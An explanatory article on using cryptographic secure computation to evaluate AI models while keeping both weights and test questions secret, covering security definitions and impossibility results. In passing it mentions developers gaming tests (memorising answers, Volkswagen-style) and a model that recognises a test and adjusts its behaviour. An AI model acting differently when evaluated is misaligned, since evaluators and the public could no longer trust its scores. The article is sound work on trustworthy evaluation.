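# Secure Computation for Evaluating an AI Model Without Revealing It

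## The parties, their secrets and the cryptographic tools

Secure computation is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data private. One of its newer uses is evaluating AI models, where an outside organisation tests a model for its abilities, its errors or whether it will help with something dangerous. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. To run a test, which consists mainly of questions, someone has to bring the questions and the weights together. The obvious ways of doing this require either the company behind the model to give up its weights or the tester to give up its questions.

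Companies have strong reasons to refuse to give outside evaluators their models' weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that public statements increasingly link the security of weights to national security. Weights have also leaked after a company shared them with selected external researchers, as Meta did with its LLaMA model in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, classify this as accidental exposure. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading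 model's weights just to keep a test secret.

Evaluators mostly send their questions to the company through an API (a service that returns the model's answers to prompts). The company then holds a copy of every question, and the questions may end up in the training data of its next model. Researchers call this benchmark contamination (a benchmark is a standard test). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by training dozens of language models on text mixed with varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same contamination.

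Contamination is common outside the laboratory too. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human-written solution, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks in a popular set of programming problems. Those problems came from public code, so they show how contamination affects a test but not how secret questions leak. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of such leaks by Simone Balloccu and colleagues, which found that 42% of the papers reviewed may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through ordinary use, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. This can happen without any cheating, because a company that trains on its users' conversations will also train on the test questions in them.

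### Who hides what from whom

The developer owns the model and the evaluator owns the test. The host runs the machines used for the evaluation, and may be the developer, the evaluator or a third company such as a cloud provider. The reader of the result may be a regulator, a customer or the public. The reader usually has no secrets to protect, but sees neither the weights nor the questions and has to take the score on trust.

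Besides the weights, Bucknall and colleagues list as developer secrets the architecture (how the model combines its numbers), the training methods and data, the procedure for drawing answers from the model, how its safeguards work, and the exact version under test, since a developer may prefer that nobody can tell whether that version is the one on sale. The evaluator wants to hide the questions and reference answers, in some fields because the material is dangerous, as with questions about cyberattacks. The grading method can also be worth hiding. If a developer knows that the evaluator will count only how many true cases a classifier catches, the developer can raise the score by making the classifier flag nearly everything, which makes it a worse classifier.

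Take a model with 8 billion parameters (another word for its weights), each of which occupies 16 bits. That makes 8×10^9 × 16 = 1.28×10^11 bits, or 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The evaluator has 1,000 secret questions x_1 to x_1000 with reference answers l_1 to l_1000. Write M for the model, and let z_i be 1 if the model's answer to x_i matches l_i and 0 if it does not. The score, in a formula adapted from Rajore and colleagues, is

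f(M) = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_1000) / 1000.

The evaluation function f is the computation that both sides agree on in advance. This f works only if a simple rule can match answers to references. Essays would need a human grader or a second model, which would make f larger.

In the ideal case, a person whom everyone trusts takes the memory stick and the question sheet into a locked room, runs the model, announces "712 out of 1,000" and destroys everything else. The evaluator learns nothing about the weights, and the developer learns nothing about the questions, beyond what can be inferred from the score. Cryptographers judge real protocols by comparing them with this imaginary arrangement, and their formal definitions of secrecy make the comparison exact.

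A trusted third party is hard to find in practice. Rajore and colleagues do include one in their benchmarking system, where the third party's machine receives both the model and the test and runs the evaluation without encryption. Bucknall and colleagues expect political resistance to such an intermediary, because developers would have to cede some control over the process and both sides would need to believe the intermediary was neutral. Even an ideal intermediary would report a correct score for the wrong model if the developer submitted a better-behaved model than the one it sells.

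### Five substitutes for the trusted person

With **functional encryption (FE)**, the developer encrypts M once and can post the encrypted version, the ciphertext, anywhere. Whoever holds the master key issues the evaluator a key for the function f. The evaluator uses that key to compute the score f(M) from the ciphertext on its own machine and sees the result directly. The scheme aims to reveal nothing else about M. However, the developer must trust the holder of the master key, who could also issue a key for a function that outputs all of M. The developer can remove that risk by holding the master key itself, but in ordinary FE it would then see the 1,000 questions, because they are part of f and whoever makes the key for f sees them.

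**Secure multiparty computation (MPC)** replaces the trusted person with an exchange of messages between two machines. The developer's machine takes in the weights, and the evaluator's takes in the questions and reference answers. They compute the score by sending each other data that looks random. The founding example, described in the LessWrong forum post *Auditor in a box*, is Andrew Yao's Millionaires' Problem of 1982, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. MPC can in principle compute any function, though the parties have to specify it formally and the overhead can be prohibitive. Neither side has to trust the other with its data, but protocols differ in how many participants may collude before secrecy fails. Rajore and colleagues point out that solutions of this kind assume every participant knows the model's architecture, so MPC hides the 8 billion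 weights but not how they are connected.

**Homomorphic encryption (HE)** lets one party compute on data that it cannot read. The evaluator encrypts its questions and reference answers under its own key and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted score. Only the evaluator can decrypt the score, whereas in FE the holder of the function key gets a readable result directly from the computation. The developer keeps the weights and cannot read the questions. The evaluator still has to trust the developer to have run the promised model on all 1,000 questions, because encryption alone does not show which computation the developer ran.

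A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces anyone who checks it that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them (Rajore and colleagues compare it to a locked box whose contents nobody can change afterwards). The developer can then prove that the committed model scores 712 on a given test, so readers don't have to trust the developer's word. However, the developer normally needs to see the test questions to construct the proof, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to keep them secret. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for auditing models with zero-knowledge proofs assume the developer has the questions. An evaluator can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the test it ran was the one it had committed to.

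**An enclave**, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that the host cannot read or alter the computation inside if the hardware works as designed. The developer and evaluator send in their encrypted secrets, and ordinary software inside processes them and outputs the score. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed report of which code is running, which both parties can check before they send anything. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer. More exactly, according to Trask and colleagues, who used an enclave in 2026 to test one of Google's Gemini models on closed questions, the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. The software inside must also not leak the secrets. An enclave can hide the model's architecture as well as its weights.

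### Curious parties and cheating parties

How much protection a protocol gives depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending malformed messages, stopping halfway or lying about an intermediate result.

A developer that answers every API query correctly but keeps the logs is semi-honest, and that is enough to contaminate a test. A protocol that is secure only against semi-honest parties would therefore deal with the accidental leaks in Balloccu's survey, but it would do less against a developer with a large contract that depends on the score. According to Rajore and colleagues, the most efficient MPC systems typically assume semi-honest behaviour, though others do not. Security against malicious parties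 controls how a party behaves during the protocol but not which input it chooses, so a cheating developer can still enter the wrong model unless it has committed to the right one beforehand.

Both terms describe people and firms, while the model counts as passive data. That assumption is harder to defend once a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour.

### The buyer, the seller and the hidden test

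An early proposal to score a hidden model on a hidden test, *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018), draws on economics as much as cryptography. It starts from George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers who cannot judge quality drive honest sellers out of business. Its main example is Volkswagen, which from 2008 sold diesel cars whose engines ran differently during emissions tests. Buyers and regulators had access to the cars but could not try infinitely many driving conditions, and Volkswagen knew which few the official test would use.

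A short lemma shows that for any finite test of a task with infinitely many possible inputs and at least two possible outputs, there is a model that gets every test item right and everything else wrong. The proof builds one by storing the correct answers to the test items and returning a wrong answer everywhere else. A lookup table of the evaluator's 1,000 answers would score 1,000 out of 1,000 and be useless for any other purpose.

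Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. The usual statistical case is much more favourable, because a score on randomly drawn questions is a good estimate of general performance as long as the model is independent of the questions. Secrecy protects that independence. An evaluator could also protect it by writing a fresh test for every model, which is expensive, or by examining everyone on the same few days, as the American SAT does (in 2017, 1.8 million candidates took seven versions of the exam). Buchsbaum and colleagues propose to keep one test secret and reuse it, with MPC computing the score Eval(T, M) of model M on test T. Because even the scores reveal a little about the test over many uses, they add random noise and announce only a pass or a fail.

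The scheme also protects the seller from the buyer. If the price depends on the score, the buyer benefits from a low score, and a buyer who could inspect the model could write questions it would get wrong. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides the model from the buyer, who can still set a hard test but cannot tailor it to that model's weaknesses.

The experiment simulated a lender with a private model for predicting returns on loans and a customer with private financial data. The model consisted of 32 decision trees with 16 end points each, and the protocol ran on three servers and could withstand one of them being malicious. Applying the model took 15.4 seconds, including 13.5 seconds of interaction between the servers, and each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others. Such a model contains roughly a thousand numbers, compared with 8 billion in the language model above.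 The experiment is therefore fair evidence that the idea works for small models, but it doesn't establish how much time and communication large ones would need, although Buchsbaum and colleagues expected the time to grow only in proportion to the size of the model and data.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues state the problem more generally, with sets. Let I_D be all the information that the developer D has, and I_E all the information that the evaluator E has; the two may overlap. Information here covers models and datasets, knowledge of what the other side is doing, and assurances, such as that a result is accurate. Let P_D be the part of I_D that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and P_E the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer. Let R_E be the part of I_D that the evaluator may require for the evaluation, and R_D the part of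 I_E that the developer may require. A privacy problem exists if P_D ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_D is not empty, meaning that one side may need something the other wants to keep private. If both are non-empty, the problem is mutual.

An evaluator who only wants a score for the 8-billion-parameter model does not need the weights themselves. They enter R_E because, without a special tool, running a model privately requires a copy of it. The developer does not need the questions either. It wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and handles its access securely, and watching the evaluation is the easiest way to check. Secure computation can shrink R_E and R_D to the score and a few assurances, which largely removes the conflict. The conflict remains if the evaluator wants to explore the model's internal activity freely, without choosing a function in advance.

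Bucknall and colleagues conclude that current practice protects the evaluator's privacy less than the developer's. External tests commonly run through an API that the developer hosts, so the developer can in principle observe everything, and the evaluator has only the developer's word that nobody keeps logs. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether this applies to external evaluations, or whether anyone could verify it. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private one. Most proposals for better access also favoured protecting the developer. Bargaining power partly explains this, since evaluations are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Most details of real access agreements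 are unpublished, so the conclusion rests on partial evidence, but the API arrangement is well documented and does expose the evaluator's questions.

Not everyone will agree that evaluators should have more secrecy. Anthropic remarked after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, though this would duplicate some work. A more serious worry is that a secret test may be bad without anyone noticing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators. Rajore and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which an auditor inspects 100 questions drawn at random from the secret set. If all 100 are sound, the auditor can declare at least 95% of the set sound, and a worse set would pass with a probability of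 at most about 0.6%. For a test of 1,000 questions, this reveals a tenth of the test to one more person.

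## Stating exactly what must stay secret: simulation and indistinguishability

The promise that an evaluator "learns only the score" is hard to prove or refute as it stands, because the evaluator already knows a good deal about the model before the test. It may have used the model through an API for months, or read in a technical report how many layers the model has. If it correctly states the number of layers after the test, that isn't evidence of a leak. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the example of an attacker who already knows that an encrypted text is in English. A workable definition has to count only what someone learns from the protocol.

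Cryptographers measure the gain by comparing two worlds. Suppose the developer encrypts its 8-billion-parameter model with an ordinary cipher, and an outsider without a key gets the ciphertext. In the real world, the outsider runs some procedure A on the ciphertext to report whatever it can about the weights. In the ideal world, a second procedure, the simulator, is given only the length of the file. If the simulator can report the same things about as often, the outsider learned nothing from the ciphertext beyond the file's length. Lindell's simulator makes up a key, encrypts a string of zeros of the right length (here 1.28×10^11 of them), runs A on the result and repeats whatever A reports. If A did noticeably better on the real ciphertext than on the encrypted zeros, it could be used to tell the two apart, which a good cipher prevents.

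"Telling apart" also has an exact meaning. Let D be any efficient procedure that looks at a sample and outputs 0 or 1. Two sources of samples, X and Y, are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such D,

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ μ(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and μ is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/λ^d for every fixed power d. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. The function 2^(−λ) is negligible, and at λ = 128 it would give an observer an advantage of about 3×10^−39. The guarantee covers only observers with limited computing time, because an observer with unlimited time could try every key.

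### From four algorithms to an encrypted model

In functional encryption the evaluator does hold a key, so a definition has to separate what the key may reveal from everything else. In 2011 Boneh, Sahai and Waters, in *Functional Encryption*, set out the four algorithms that make up such a scheme. Applied to the evaluation of a model M, they are:

- **Setup(λ) → (pp, mk)** produces public parameters pp, which anyone may have, and a master key mk.
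- **KeyGen(mk, f) → sk_f** produces a key for one evaluation function f, with the 1,000 questions and reference answers built in.
- **Enc(pp, M) → c** turns the plaintext, here the model's weights, into a ciphertext c.
- **Dec(sk_f, c) → f(M)** returns the score, say 712 out of 1,000.

A model can be treated as the plaintext. Boneh and colleagues give the example of an encrypted program, with a key that reveals only the program's output on one input. A language model is a program in this sense, and a prompt is its input. The evaluator could receive one key that runs the model on all 1,000 questions and returns the total, or 1,000 keys that each return one answer. The evaluator can learn far more from the 1,000 keys, and no definition of secrecy can protect information that the keys are meant to reveal.

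Every ciphertext also reveals something to people without a key, usually the length of the plaintext. Boneh and colleagues model this as the output of an "empty key" that everybody holds. For the example model, the empty key reveals a size of 16 gigabytes, from which anyone can estimate the number of parameters. A developer who wanted to hide the size would have to pad the file.

The definitions below protect M but not f. *A Survey on Functional Encryption* (Mascia, Sala and Villa, 2021) explains that a scheme in which anyone can encrypt cannot in general hide the function behind a key, because whoever has sk_f can encrypt their own plaintexts and see the results. A developer who obtained the evaluator's key could encrypt trial models and read off each score, so the evaluator has to guard the key as carefully as the questions.

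### A guessing game with two models

Researchers first defined the security of such schemes through a game between an attacker, here the evaluator, and a referee:

1. The referee runs Setup and gives the attacker pp.
2. The attacker asks for keys for functions f_1, f_2 and so on, and receives each of them.
3. The attacker names two models, M_0 and M_1, of the same length. They must satisfy f_i(M_0) = f_i(M_1) for every key that the attacker holds. The referee flips a coin b and returns Enc(pp, M_b).
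4. The attacker may ask for more keys under the same condition, and then guesses b.

A scheme has indistinguishability-based security if no efficient attacker can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. The game lets the attacker choose the two models, which a real evaluator cannot do, so that the definition covers the worst case. An attacker that cannot tell apart two models it wrote itself will do no better with models it has never seen.

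No useful scheme could pass without the condition in step 3. If M_0 scored 712 and M_1 scored 698, the attacker could work out b by decrypting the score, which it is allowed to learn. If both models score 712, the pair is admissible, and the ciphertexts must look alike even if the models answered different questions correctly and only one of them will help with a cyberattack. There are many admissible pairs, because the weights have 2^(1.28×10^11) possible settings and there are only 1,001 possible scores, an average of about 2^(1.28×10^11 − 10) settings per score.

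Boneh and colleagues describe a simple scheme that passes the game when the list of possible functions f_1, …, f_s is short. Setup creates a separate public and private key for each function, using ordinary public-key encryption. To encrypt M, the developer computes every output f_1(M), …, f_s(M) and encrypts each one under that function's public key. The function key for f_i is the i-th private key. The ciphertext grows with the number of tests, and the developer has to know every test beforehand because it runs them all itself, so the scheme is little use to an evaluator with secret questions.

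### Building the evaluator's view from the score alone

The simulation definition uses the two worlds again, which *On the Achievability of Simulation-Based Security for Functional Encryption* (De Caro, Iovino and colleagues, 2013) presents as a pair of experiments. In the real experiment, the referee runs Setup, the attacker collects keys and picks a model M, and the referee returns Enc(pp, M). The attacker may then collect more keys before outputting anything it likes, such as its best reconstruction of some of the weights.

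In the ideal experiment, Setup and the early keys are genuine, but nobody encrypts M. The simulator receives pp, the length of M, the keys issued so far and the outputs f_1(M), …, f_q(M), and must use these to produce a fake ciphertext. If the attacker later requests a key for another function g, the simulator receives g(M) and makes up a key that decrypts the fake ciphertext to g(M). The scheme is simulation-secure if every efficient attacker has an efficient simulator for which no efficient observer can tell the results of the two experiments apart.

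The observer sees M as well as the attacker's output, so the fake view has to fit this particular model. The observer also sees the list of requested functions. De Caro and Iovino explain in *On the Power of Rewinding Simulators in Functional Encryption* why such a list was needed by Boneh and colleagues, whose simulator asks for outputs itself. Without the list, the simulator could request the identity function, which returns M unchanged, and then imitate any scheme perfectly, including an insecure one.

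For the example test, the simulator is given the questions, the reference answers, the score of 712 and the length of the weights. It can write a stand-in model and encrypt that. The stand-in is a lookup table, like the one in the lemma by Buchsbaum and colleagues, that stores 712 right answers and 288 wrong ones and is padded to 16 gigabytes. The real model and the stand-in have the same score, so if the scheme passes the guessing game, the evaluator cannot tell their ciphertexts apart and the simulation succeeds. This argument requires that every key request come before the ciphertext and that the scheme accept any program of the right length as a plaintext. If the scheme accepted only weights for one fixed architecture, the simulator would have to train a stand-in to score exactly 712. That seems feasible given the answers, but no one has proved it.

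O'Neill (2010), in *Definitional Issues in Functional Encryption*, proved the general form of this result. He calls a scheme preimage sampleable if, roughly, an efficient procedure can find a plaintext that produces the given outputs under the given functions. For such schemes, the two definitions are equivalent if the attacker requests all its keys in advance.

Conversely, every simulation-secure scheme also passes the guessing game, with no such condition. If M_0 and M_1 have the same permitted outputs, the simulator receives the same information about both and produces the same fake view. Both real views are indistinguishable from that fake view, so an efficient attacker cannot tell the two real views apart.

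The simulation definition also covers protocols in which the parties exchange messages, such as secure multiparty computation. Lindell defines a party's view as its input, its random choices and every message it receives. If the parties are semi-honest, a simulator must be able to produce that view from the party's input and output alone. So someone with only the question sheet and the number 712 could have written the evaluator's whole record of the exchange.

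### Keys before and after the ciphertext

De Caro and colleagues describe an attacker's opportunities with three numbers, (q_1, ℓ, q_2). The attacker may request q_1 keys before it sees any ciphertext (non-adaptive requests), then receive ℓ ciphertexts, and then request q_2 more keys (adaptive requests). An evaluator that fixes one test before the developer publishes one encrypted model needs (1, 1, 0). An evaluator that writes 20 follow-up tests after seeing the first score needs (1, 1, 20), and if the developer also publishes a new version every month for a year, ℓ rises to 12. Selective security weakens the definition further by making the attacker name its two models before it sees the public parameters. Mascia and colleagues call it artificial but beneficial. In some cases, a selectively secure scheme can be turned into one that is fully secure under the guessing game.

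Late key requests are much harder to simulate than early ones, as the envelope scheme shows. Suppose the evaluator asks for the key to f_3 only after receiving the ciphertext. The simulator has already produced s sealed envelopes without access to any of the results. It is now given f_3(M) = 712 and must supply a key that opens the third envelope to 712, although it sealed something else inside. With an ordinary cipher, nobody can in general construct such a key for an existing ciphertext. This difficulty doesn't arise in the guessing game, because the referee always encrypts a real model.

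Boneh and colleagues repair the scheme with a random oracle, an idealised public function H whose random outputs can be learned only by querying it. The developer puts a random string r_3 in the envelope and publishes H(r_3) ⊕ f_3(M) next to it, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR, so the random value H(r_3) hides f_3(M). In the ideal experiment the simulator also answers the queries to H, so it can publish a random string first and later choose H(r_3) to make the result 712. In practice a fixed hash function replaces H, and nobody can choose its values afterwards, so the proof describes an idealised system. *Impossibility of Simulation Secure Functional Encryption Even with Random Oracles*, by Agrawal, Koppula and Waters, shows that for some functions no scheme can be simulation-secure, even with a random oracle.

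### A scheme that hands over the plaintext and passes

The guessing game is easier to satisfy, and for some functions far too easy. Boneh and colleagues show this with a one-way permutation π. A permutation maps strings of a given length to strings of the same length, with no two inputs sharing an output. It is one-way if anyone can quickly compute π(x) from x but nobody can efficiently recover x from π(x). Suppose everyone is allowed to learn π(x) for a plaintext x, and nothing else about x.

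The sensible scheme sets Enc(pp, x) = π(x), while the careless one sets Enc(pp, x) = x and so publishes the plaintext. In the guessing game, the attacker must name two plaintexts with π(x_0) = π(x_1). Because π never gives two inputs the same output, x_0 and x_1 must be identical. The referee then returns the same ciphertext whichever way the coin falls, so the attacker guesses correctly exactly half the time and the careless scheme passes.

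The scheme fails under the simulation definition. If x is chosen at random, an attacker in the real experiment can read x directly from the ciphertext, but an efficient simulator has only π(x) and would have to invert a one-way permutation to output x.

The example also works when the output isn't public. Boneh and colleagues adapt it to a single function key by encrypting x with an ordinary cipher and using that cipher's private key as the key for π. The ciphertext hides x from outsiders, but the key holder can read x in full, and the scheme still satisfies the indistinguishability definition. Mascia and colleagues extend the example to any number of keys, each for a different permutation of the plaintext.

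### Scores, probabilities and the supply of second models

How much this matters for evaluating a model depends on what f returns. If f returns a single score, an attacker can easily find two different models that both score 712. A scheme that sent the weights unencrypted would then fail at the first attempt, because the attacker could see from the weights which model it was.

Suppose instead that f returns the model's full output probabilities. At each position in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. If, for example, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each probability takes 16 bits, one position for each of the 1,000 questions gives 1.6×10^9 bits. Eighty positions per question give 1.28×10^11 bits, as many as the weights. With 80 or more positions per question, counting alone no longer guarantees that at least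 two settings of the weights share the same outputs.

If no two different models produce the same output under the function key, the guessing game tests nothing. The attacker can't submit two models that assign one token probabilities of 0.9312 and 0.9308, because the key's output already distinguishes them. It can only submit a model and an exact copy. The developer could then encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher, give the evaluator the ordinary private key, and call it a function key. This scheme would pass even though the evaluator could decrypt all 16 gigabytes. If the probabilities were public, as on a leaderboard, the developer could post the weights unencrypted and still pass.

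In a real neural network, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the answers, at least in exact arithmetic. Some weights may also go unused in a given test, such as the input values for tokens that don't appear in it. The attacker can submit pairs of models that differ only in these ways, so a scheme that posts the complete weight file would fail. But a scheme could put the neurons in a standard order, hide the unused weights and disclose the rest. If the permitted outputs determine the disclosed weights, that scheme passes, and the evaluator gets what is, for most purposes, a working copy of the model.

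Whether this harms the developer depends on how hard it is to compute the weights from the probabilities. If it is easy, the developer effectively revealed the model by agreeing to f, and no encryption scheme could have prevented that. If it is infeasible, the evaluator has learned something it could not feasibly have computed from the permitted outputs alone.

This kind of leak can expose much less than the whole model. De Caro and colleagues describe O'Neill's version of the counterexample, which uses two functions, f and g. Two plaintexts have the same value under f exactly when they have the same value under g, but g is hard to compute from f. A key for f that also revealed g would pass the guessing game. For a language model, f could return probabilities on harmless questions, and g could return the model's answers to questions about weapons.

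### A simulator with unlimited time

*Functional Encryption: New Perspectives and Lower Bounds* (Agrawal, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2012) proposes a definition between the other two in strength. It keeps the real and ideal experiments but puts no limit on the simulator's running time, while the attacker and the observer must still be efficient. A scheme with an efficient simulator automatically meets this definition, because the definition allows simulators of any speed. A scheme that meets it also passes the guessing game, because the argument from M_0 to the shared fake view and on to M_1 does not depend on the simulator's running time.

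Given the output probabilities, a simulator with unlimited time can try the 2^(1.28×10^11) possible settings of the weights until one reproduces those probabilities, and then encrypt that model. In the permutation example, it can try every string until it finds the x that gives π(x), so the careless scheme that publishes x counts as secure under this definition as well.

We can therefore test any proposed evaluation function f by checking whether an unlimited computer could learn more about M from f(M) than an efficient one could. If it could, both the guessing game and the unlimited simulator are inadequate, because under both, everything that the output determines counts as already disclosed, however long it would take to work out. Boneh and colleagues similarly concluded from their example that the game does not account for secrecy that depends on a computation being hard. A single score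 looks safe by this test, because it gives any computer at most about ten bits of information, and an efficient program can write a model with a given score. Full output probabilities on many questions are less clearly safe, because they may determine the weights without providing any practical way to calculate them.

De Caro and Iovino propose another intermediate definition. Their simulator is efficient but can rewind the attacker, running parts of it again from an earlier point. It may therefore learn outputs that the attacker would have requested in some other valid run. The definition still implies security in the guessing game and seems to exclude the careless scheme. De Caro and Iovino also proved that for some functions no scheme can meet the definition with negligible error.

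### The case for each definition

Simulation is closer to what the developer wants because it compares the evaluation directly with the locked room that releases only the score. Later work mostly treats it as the standard to aim for. *Simulation-Secure Functional Encryption in the Bounded Storage Model* (2023) calls it the ideal and stronger notion. *Unclonable Functional Encryption* (2024) notes that researchers generally prefer it, though indistinguishability can be easier to achieve and still has important applications.

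Indistinguishability is attractive partly for historical reasons. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1984 that the guessing game and the simulation definition are equivalent for ordinary public-key encryption, and the game is easier to work with. According to Barbosa and Farshim's *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes*, researchers then used games for one new kind of encryption after another, tacitly assuming that the equivalence still held. O'Neill showed that it does not hold for functional encryption in general, and called this alarming because so much work relied on it.

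A scheme that passes the game with one ciphertext also passes with many, which matters to a developer with more than one model to protect. De Caro and Iovino credit this result to Agrawal, Gorbunov and colleagues. Suppose the developer publishes ten encrypted versions, and an attacker tries to distinguish one series of ten models from another, where the two models in each position have the same permitted outputs. Changing the first series into the second by replacing one ciphertext at a time takes ten steps. If the attacker's guesses shift noticeably over the ten steps, they must shift noticeably in at least one of them, and that step amounts to winning the game with a single ciphertext. The attacker's advantage against ten versions is therefore at most ten times the advantage against one. Simulation security has no such general rule, and for some functions it is achievable for a number of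 ciphertexts fixed in advance but impossible for an unlimited number.

A scheme that passes the game can also serve as raw material for a simulation-secure one. De Caro and colleagues add a hidden switch, called flag, to every plaintext and a spare slot, called value, to every key. In simplified form, decryption then computes

F((f, value), (M, flag)) = f(M) if flag = 0, and value if flag = 1.

An honest developer always sets the flag to 0. The simulator encrypts a dummy model with the flag set to 1 and writes 712 into the key, so the evaluator sees 712 in both cases. The real model and the dummy are then an admissible pair in the guessing game, and the game's guarantee makes them indistinguishable. The full construction encrypts the value, because a key might reveal what its slot contains. This solves the permutation problem because every model now has a partner with the same permitted outputs,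 even when no other real model does. However, the designer must fix in advance the number of ciphertexts and the number of keys issued before encryption, though the number of later keys can be unlimited.

Barbosa and Farshim found that the simulation definition by Boneh and colleagues accepts a plainly insecure scheme, because its simulator generates the public parameters, which no real attacker can do. Suppose the permitted function π is a trapdoor permutation, a one-way permutation with a secret shortcut for reversing it. A simulator that generates π can keep the shortcut, recover x from π(x) and so imitate a scheme that sends x in the clear. O'Neill's definition prevents this by giving the simulator honestly generated parameters, as in the experiments described above. Barbosa and Farshim add a separate requirement, setup security, to stop the holder of the master key from using it to learn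 more from a permitted output than the output should reveal.

Boneh and colleagues' definition may also be too strict because, as Bellare and O'Neill (2012) point out in *Semantically-Secure Functional Encryption*, it implicitly covers a selective opening attack. In this attack, the attacker first collects ciphertexts and then obtains keys that open some of them. Protecting against it is hard even for ordinary encryption, and goes beyond the basic idea that a key should reveal only f(M). Bellare and O'Neill use the connection to explain why the definition is impossible to meet for some functions, and they propose two alternatives that don't cover the attack.

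## Publishing an encrypted model for any evaluator: the functional encryption impossibility results

A developer would find it most convenient to encrypt its 8-billion-parameter model once, post the ciphertext on a public website and go offline. Evaluators could then keep obtaining function keys for new tests for years.

Cryptographers have proved that no scheme can offer all of this with simulation-based security for every function. In each proof, the simulator would have to fit more information into a ciphertext or a key than it can hold. Which one is too short depends on whether the evaluators request their keys before or after the developer publishes, so the timing of the requests matters as much as the number of keys.

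### Many encrypted models and one late key

Boneh and colleagues gave a proof in 2011 that already applies to a much simpler task than testing a model. In identity-based encryption, every ciphertext carries a name, such as an email address, and the key for a name opens only the ciphertexts that carry it. Let L be the length of such a key in bits and λ the security parameter. In simplified form, the proof has four steps:

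1. The attacker picks L + λ random bits and receives an encryption of each one, all under the same name.
2. It then requests the key for that name and opens every ciphertext. In the real experiment, it gets its own bits back.
3. In the ideal experiment, the simulator has to produce the L + λ ciphertexts without knowing any of the bits. It learns them only when the key request arrives, and must then supply a key that opens the existing ciphertexts to exactly those bits.
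4. Once the ciphertexts exist, each possible key opens them to one particular string of bits. There are at most 2^L keys but 2^(L+λ) strings, so the chance that some key fits a random string is at most 2^L / 2^(L+λ) = 2^(−λ).

The argument follows Jesper Nielsen's work on non-committing encryption, in which a simulator can produce a ciphertext first and decide later which message it contains. Nielsen showed that no scheme without interaction allows this for an unlimited number of messages.

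The attacker in the original proof requests two keys. The extra key is for a name that the attacker computes by hashing the ciphertexts. It is needed because the definition that Boneh and colleagues used lets the simulator choose when to request outputs, and the hash shows that the ciphertexts already existed when the simulator made its first request. Later definitions require the simulator to produce the ciphertexts first, so one late key is enough. The original proof also treated the hash function as an idealised random one, an assumption that, according to De Caro and colleagues, Bellare and O'Neill later removed.

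For a developer, the ciphertexts would be successive versions of its model, and the late key would be for a test that someone writes after all of them have appeared. The proof implies that the key must be at least as long as all the results combined. A score out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so twelve monthly versions require a key of at least about 120 bits. A key that contains 1,000 questions of 1,000 bits each (about 125 characters) is a million bits long, so the counting argument would rule out a key of that length only after the developer had published about 100,000 versions.

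### One encrypted model and unlimited early keys

That argument doesn't apply to a developer with a single model, but another by Agrawal, Gorbunov and colleagues does. It uses a pseudorandom function F(s, x). Anyone with the secret seed s can compute it quickly for an input x, but its outputs look random to anyone without the seed. The proof needs only a weak version, whose outputs look random when the inputs are random. Suppose that each output is one bit, the plaintext is the seed, and the function key for x reveals only F(s, x). Let C be the ciphertext length in bits.

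1. The attacker requests keys for q random inputs x_1, …, x_q.
2. It picks a random seed s and receives one ciphertext.
3. It decrypts the ciphertext with all q keys and checks the results against F(s, x_1), …, F(s, x_q). In the real experiment, they match.
4. In the ideal experiment, the simulator receives the q output bits but not the seed. The attacker already has its keys, so the simulator can't change them. It has to write a ciphertext that produces the right bit under every key.
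5. Now replace the q outputs with real coin flips. The simulator must succeed almost as often as before, because otherwise anyone could tell F from coin flips by running the simulator and checking whether its ciphertext worked.
6. With the keys fixed, each ciphertext decrypts to one particular string of q bits. There are at most 2^C ciphertexts and 2^q strings, so the simulator succeeds with probability at most 2^(C−q). If q = C + λ, that is 2^(−λ).

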